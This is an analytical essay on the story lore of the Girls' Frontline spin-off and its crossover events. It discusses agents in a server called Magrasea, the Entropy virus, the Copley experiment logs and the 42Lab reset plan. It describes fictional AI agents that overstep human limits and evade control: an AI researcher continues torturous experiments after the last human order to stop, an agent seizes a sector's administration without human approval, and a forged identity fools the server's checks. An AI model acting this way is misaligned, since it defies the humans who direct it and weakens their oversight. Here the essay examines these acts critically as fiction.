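Hannah's official designation is T1642, according to IOP Wiki's *Hannah*. When a sector loses its administrator, the Sanctifiers usually help choose the next one. Hannah took over without them, and the authorities have no information on file about her model. Only a few of Magrasea's agents have noticed that an agent the Sanctifiers would have deleted on sight now runs a large sector, and that no human put her there.

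She runs Rossum well. Order returned quickly, research resumed, and the traders came to regard the sector as one of the most prosperous in Magrasea. Her profile credits her with an unusual talent for getting around obstacles instead of attacking them. The Rewrite Plan fits that description, since it would have made the Sanctifiers stop hunting her without her having to defeat them all. Her record supports the idea that an agent above the limit need not be dangerous better than Riko's impressions do. She is still only one case, and the other T-series agents didn't live long enough to provide more evidence.

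Hannah spends the surplus operand on defence because the battle with the Sanctifiers convinced her that Rossum could not rely on the Oasis for everything. She also proposed a giant operand railgun, which Rossum developed with the Cyclopes and Helios sectors.

In her most radical change, Hannah has begun installing emotional modules, which Rossum previously banned, in both new and older agents. Critics expected the expense to drain the sector's reserves, but its income and research output rose. Quite a few agents opposed her policies once they had the modules, and Hannah dismissed their objections by pointing to the flow of operand.

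That was a good answer to anyone worried about the cost, but it didn't help an agent who disliked having her mind altered, and the profile mentions no way for such an agent to refuse. Hannah had once objected when Turing and Antonina decided her future without her. As administrator, she makes similar decisions for everyone else in Rossum, though on far better terms than the Sanctifiers offered.

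## The Entropy virus, the Copley experiments and the plan to wipe the server

When Hannah put Rossum behind a Sandbox Barrier, she gave up the Sanctifiers' protection against real viruses. The worst of these is Entropy, which devours minds and turns their owners into monsters called Entropics. According to TV Tropes' *Girls' Frontline*, the main story doesn't reveal the Entropics until its fifth chapter, set in an artist's private sector called Pierides. Rossum later develops its railgun to fight them.

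### How Entropy takes over a mind

Entropics are purplish-black and secrete a liquid that infects agents and corrodes sectors. According to the glossary on IOP Wiki, an infected agent is in most danger if it falls into a coma. Its consciousness then sinks to the Tertiary Level, the deepest layer of its mind. Unless the agent wakes in time, the virus devours its neural cloud, takes control and turns it into another Entropic. The Chinese text on wikiwiki.jp uses the same word for this coma and for the Dolls' deep sleep in their neural cocoons.

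The only treatment the glossary lists is the Entropy Limiter, a device that a group called the Guardians made from data they obtained in the Copley Sector. It holds back an infected agent's transformation, though only to some extent, according to the Japanese version.

The crossover story *My Dearest* gives a timeline for the infection. Two infected Dolls have passed an infection rate of 30%, and their friends expect repeated shutdowns followed by hibernation. Dr Persica tells the squad it has one day before the virus reaches the base layer of the Dolls' minds and rewrites them beyond recovery, or about three days if the Dolls hibernate. Unconsciousness therefore delays the virus in this story, whereas in the glossary it lets the virus take over, and the difference is not explained.

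Against an enemy like this, the Sanctifiers' suspicion makes more sense, and they also turn it on themselves. IOP Wiki's *Horizon Record*, a collection of documents from the game, includes a rulebook for Sanctifiers fighting in the Tartarus Sector. The rulebook never names the enemy, but Entropy would fit. Each Sanctifier must store its orders and its knowledge of itself in four formats, and check every six time units that the four versions still match. It must delete any comrade who uses the wrong encoding, and in some circumstances itself. The precautions are meant for a mind that may be corrupted without noticing. They are as harsh as the rules for displaced Dolls, but they address a real threat.

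### The Copley logs

In a hidden underground room in Copley, the marine ecologist's sector, the Professor and Antonina find logs by an AI program that has been experimenting on a captive Entropic. IOP Wiki's glossary includes excerpts from the logs.

In the first, 643 days have passed since the former person in charge ordered the experiment to end. The researcher has received an order "from Magrasea" to restart it the next day. Report 1286 describes cutting the captive's torso into 24 parts to see how fast it regenerates. The captive struggled for 19 hours until it had fully recovered, and the researcher found no change in the rate. Work then stalled. The researcher asked the current person in charge for the former one's data and got no answer.

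By Report 1305, the researcher is feeding the captive five "disposable" agents from the sector at a time. The captive consumes them all, and after observing it for 15 hours, the researcher prepares to cut it up again. The loss of agents has begun to affect Copley's ecological work, but the person in charge does not object. Since no human can be reached, the researcher follows that person's wishes. The researcher also notices slight fluctuations in its own mind.

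In Report 1413, the researcher adds Sanctifiers to the feed, mixed with agents in a set ratio. The captive eats them too and shows no sign of multiplying, one of the things the researcher seems to be testing for. After this failure, the researcher writes that long self-determination has altered its mind. It adds that the clearer its thoughts become, the harder it finds the procedures to accept. Its mind almost seems to slow down when it faces the captive. An earlier report had ruled out any direct effect of Entropy on the researcher, so the researcher suspects damage from when the current person in charge took over.

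Report 2314 contains only an erroneous computation. The researcher's mind is failing quickly, and the researcher switches off some of its modules on instructions from the person in charge. About 34 hours before its basic functions stop, it finds a recording of unknown origin that will play just before its mind is purged. It cannot open the recording, but a voice in its head says to keep it. It thinks it may wander the "cage" forever and hopes intruders will not fall into its trap too easily.

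It is unknown who is in charge. The post changed hands in a "takeover", and its new holder still answers, at least sometimes, when no human can, so the holder is probably an AI. If the former holder was the human owner, the last human instruction was to stop, and the researcher would be torturing the captive against that instruction while believing it was doing its duty.

### What Demiurge wanted

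The captive was labeled Alpha in the reports, but the Exiles call it Demiurge because it repeatedly sent that word as a message. In Plato, the demiurge is the craftsman who shapes the world, and in Gnostic writings it is a lesser god who made a flawed one. It is unknown whether the captive was naming itself, its tormentor or someone else.

The glossary describes the change in the captive differently in each of its three languages. In English, it "gradually started expressing certain desires". The Chinese on wikiwiki.jp is closer to saying that it began to want to express itself, and in the Japanese, a self awoke in it. All three describe more than a virus copying itself, but the Chinese wording is the weakest because it requires only that the captive was trying to communicate.

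Demiurge might struggle without suffering. A severed limb can twitch without feeling anything, and a virus might struggle because doing so helps it survive. But the Exiles have little ground to dismiss Demiurge for being a program or for being on the Sanctifiers' list of viruses, since they are programs on that list too. Demiurge struggled for nineteen hours and repeatedly tried to send a message, which is about as much evidence of a mind as many of Magrasea's agents ever show.

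Demiurge is also dangerous, which would justify confining it and perhaps killing it, but not cutting it up again after the last attempt taught the researcher nothing. Its ability to regrow its body doesn't excuse the torture either, and makes its position worse because the experiment never has to end. Calling the torture harmless because Demiurge recovers would follow the same reasoning as Faith, who called T1641's deletion harmless because the sector could produce her again.

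The strongest defence of the work is the limiter, which helps infected agents keep their minds. The Guardians made it from Copley data, though the glossary does not specify which data. If it depended on these experiments, the researcher's cruelty may have saved people. That would be a reason to use the existing results, but it would not show that every cut was necessary. It would also do nothing for the agents fed to the captive, whose deaths the log presents as a problem mainly because Copley needed their labour.

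The researcher deserves some sympathy. It mistakes the beginnings of a conscience for a fault, as a Sanctifier would, and plans to report it to the person in charge. Orders may have left it no choice. But the researcher is easy to sympathize with because it can describe its distress in good prose, while Demiurge has only one word and the agents Demiurge ate left none.

The Exiles show that an Entropic can be treated differently. They found a tiny one in Copley, made it harmless and put it in Antonina's care. But Copley's methods are also used in the Oasis, the Exiles' home. A file in the collection on IOP Wiki follows Touraine, a researcher there who studies another virus, Uhluhtc ("Cthulhu" backwards). She infects rats whose code comes from the minds of agents, starting with a basic agent and eventually using her own. Her handwriting deteriorates, an alarm goes off, and she fails an assessment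 of her mind. The safety rules at the start of the file cover containment and permission, and they cover the rats only as possible sources of infection.

### Other sectors without humans

As in Copley, work in the Cyclopes sector continued with no one to stop it. In the second chapter, according to TV Tropes, the Exiles find agents there who shoot one another dead, reset and start again. The resets make this war possible, as regeneration does for the Copley experiments. Because she enjoys battle, a Greater Sanctifier named Raven arranged the war by putting a firewall between the fighters and the agents who directed them.

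Choco is trapped in loops in Helios because the sector's administrator deliberately resets everything whenever a reactor explodes. The former administrator of Ascension, a sector for research on artificial limbs and organs, reacted to the humans' disappearance by trying to create a god greater than humans. None of these agents simply rebelled, and most kept doing some version of what humans had wanted, though they caused harm that a human might not have accepted.

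### The Guardians and the second Wipe-off

The cause of the Wipe-off Incident, the accident that stranded the Dolls, is still unclear. The glossary calls it a major incident during an official trial and names no culprit. In *My Dearest*, Persicaria tells the Commander that a large part of the project's data mysteriously vanished and that 42Lab has reached no conclusion. But she is hiding a good deal from him at that point, and her account seems to mix the accident with a second disappearance that she helped to plan.

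The Guardians are almost as mysterious. Their members include Hatsuchiri, Sueyoi and De Lacey, and their slogan is "For Arcadia", after a stronghold whose details the glossary lists as unknown. Their aim differs from the Oasis's. Arcadia traditionally means an unspoiled paradise, so they may want a permanent home inside Magrasea instead of a way out, but this is a guess from the name. They later work with the Exiles.

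That cooperation appears in the flashbacks of *My Dearest*, which also give the best available account of how the main story ends. Persicaria gathers everyone in the Oasis and tells them to archive their research. Once they finish, Magrasea will carry out a second Wipe-off Incident. She and the Professor made the plan with representatives of the Exiles, the Guardians, the sector administrators and even the Greater Sanctifiers, who once hunted the Dolls. The flashbacks do not show how the Sanctifiers became allies.

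This second Wipe-off seems to have been an escape, despite its name. Hackers were attacking Dr Persica's servers more and more often and had exposed Magrasea's location. 42Lab was pressing her to reveal the Professor's identity. The Professor said the server held so many secrets that no organisation would let one person control them. He therefore gave Persicaria the authority to move Magrasea, and more than a year later Dr Persica describes it as still "in exile". 42Lab recovered some of the missing data and built a new Magrasea from it, without the original inhabitants.

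The Professor returned to his body as the Commander, and Persicaria erased his memories of Magrasea at his request. The Dolls with counterparts in the real world also returned, and Dr Persica merged each pair into a single mind with both sets of memories. She told Lewis, a Doll who designed toys, to expect no rejection because both sets were essentially Lewis's own. Another Doll, Jiangyu, was fine at once, while a third, Lind, shut herself in her room for a week and ate lollipops.

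A merger is much kinder than a reset because nobody's past disappears, but it is still drastic for two individuals who have lived apart for years. Lewis had agreed to go back, but the flashbacks do not show anyone asking the Lewis who was already there.

Before the departure, Lewis asked whether it was fair that only some of them could leave. Persicaria, Sol and Croque also wanted to be with the Professor, and others had research the world needed. Nobody answered her. The Exiles had set out to find a way home, but only Dolls who already had a life there could return.

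### 42Lab's case for a reset

About ten years later, Entropy appears in the real world. This story is told in a crossover event in *Girls' Frontline 2: Exilium*, the sequel to the original game. IOP Wiki's *Project Neural Convergence* dates the event to 8–30 September 2025 in China and 8–28 January 2026 in English. The fan translation follows the Chinese script and differs from the official English in details such as Antonina's alias, which is "Network Security Assistant" in one and "Network Security Helper" in the other. The event page confirms much of the cast, the villain's name and a memorial to the fighting in Cyclopes, but it has no plot summary, so the account below depends on the translation.

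The Entropy virus has infected a squad of Dolls under the Commander, who now travels in a mobile base called the Elmo. 42Lab traces the virus to the rebuilt Magrasea and leans toward resetting the server, which would wipe the infected data and minds. There is no cure, and developing a separate one for every Doll would be an endless task because Entropy changes with everything it absorbs and takes a different form in each victim. Most of 42Lab considers it suicidal to send a Doll or another AI inside to look for a better solution.

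This is a reasonable case for quarantine, especially since the virus has already escaped. But a reset would not cure the Dolls outside, and it might destroy the source code needed to make an antivirus. Lewis, who now works for 42Lab, says the institute has hesitated because the server's data are important, and does not mention the agents who live there as a reason.

Dr Persica wants to collect the source code and develop the antivirus from it. Human minds resist Entropy for longer than Dolls' minds do, so she asks the Commander to go in with Lewis. Lewis warns him that a heavy infection could harm a human even more than a Doll, and tells him he may refuse. Dr Persica also has a personal motive, because she promised two friends she would protect the project and everything connected with Magrasea. Groza, the squad's captain, objects that the Commander's safety matters more than the squad's,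 but he goes anyway because losing them would leave him with nothing.

Dr Persica's plan did not rule out deletion, though it sounded like an alternative. If 42Lab chose to erase Magrasea, Lewis was to carry out the order, and she already had the necessary code with her. Dr Persica knew this and let Lewis go. The Commander learns of it only after Lewis has decided to use the code on both herself and the virus.

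Inside, the Commander meets child agents in Rossum, the last inhabited sector. One of them, H3061, gives him their research and says their mission will be complete if he can get it out. Like 42Lab, she sees the data as the part of Rossum most worth saving. The Commander tells her not to give up yet.

### Beelneith

The Entropics he fights speak and move like Dolls he knows. Two of them fight like the sisters Jiangyu and Daiyan, and when both are dying, one drags itself over to cover the other. Persicaria assures him that they are viruses born from data and have no consciousness "in any real sense". She may be right, since the real sisters are safe elsewhere. But she gives no way to test this, and she had earlier apologised to another Entropic before cutting off its tentacles.

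Their leader, Beelneith, undoubtedly has a mind. She grew out of the research data that Lewis brought to 42Lab, mixed with the feelings of the Dolls who had parted from the Professor. Persicaria explains that Beelneith inherited their strongest emotions but almost none of their memories. Beelneith therefore loves the Professor without having known him, and wants to keep him forever in a Magrasea without war or injustice.

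Persicaria argues that the Dolls also felt trust and the hope of meeting again, which Beelneith cannot understand because she did not share their life. The game earlier treated shared history as a large part of what makes someone the same person, and Beelneith retains the longing without that history.

The Commander's arrival nearly proves 42Lab right. Beelneith steals his permissions as the Professor and uses them to seal the server so nobody inside or outside can interfere. She also broadcasts the Elmo's position to its enemies. Lewis opens an exit for the others and stays behind, planning to destroy both herself and Beelneith once Beelneith has consumed her. Lewis's last backup is in Magrasea, so she would not come back. Dr Persica puts the chance of a successful rescue at 50% at most, but the Commander returns.

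The Commander and Persicaria swap appearances and signatures, which fools the server's most powerful virus just as the same kind of forgery fooled the server's identity check. Once they have recovered Lewis, the Commander lets himself be absorbed by Beelneith and injects himself with the hastily finished antivirus. The antivirus weakens Beelneith enough for Persicaria to break into her mind. Outside, the Exiles come out of hiding to suppress the squad's infection and defend the Elmo. They and the Dolls who had gone home then send operand to Lewis, who breaks through Beelneith's armour.

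Beelneith had consumed most of the server's population and was still a threat, so the Exiles had good reason to stop her, but her end is uncomfortable. Persicaria removes the core data that hold her together, and Antonina calls what is left a time bomb. It begs them not to hurt it, and Lewis apologises and shoots. Persicaria has already told Beelneith that someone woke her by force and filled her with things she could not understand, which makes her a victim of the same plot as everyone else.

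### What the rescue saved

The antivirus works and restores all the data that Entropy consumed. The agents the virus swallowed can be reset, and with Antonina's help they recover their memories instead of returning to factory settings. If 42Lab had wiped the infected data first, it would probably have destroyed these people while they could still be saved. That is the best argument for Dr Persica's plan, though she could not have known it would turn out so well, and it made the danger worse for a while.

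The Commander also regains the most important of his lost memories. Persicaria gives him the project's research, and Dr Persica agrees to tell 42Lab that the same unknown hacker as ten years before stole it. The Exiles go back into hiding. They hope to meet him next in the real world, but they would need bodies, and Antonina thinks making them would be far too risky.

They have not found the person who turned their data into Beelneith. Antonina is sure it was someone inside 42Lab. She can think of only two people who could handle Entropy's code so easily, but she does not name them.
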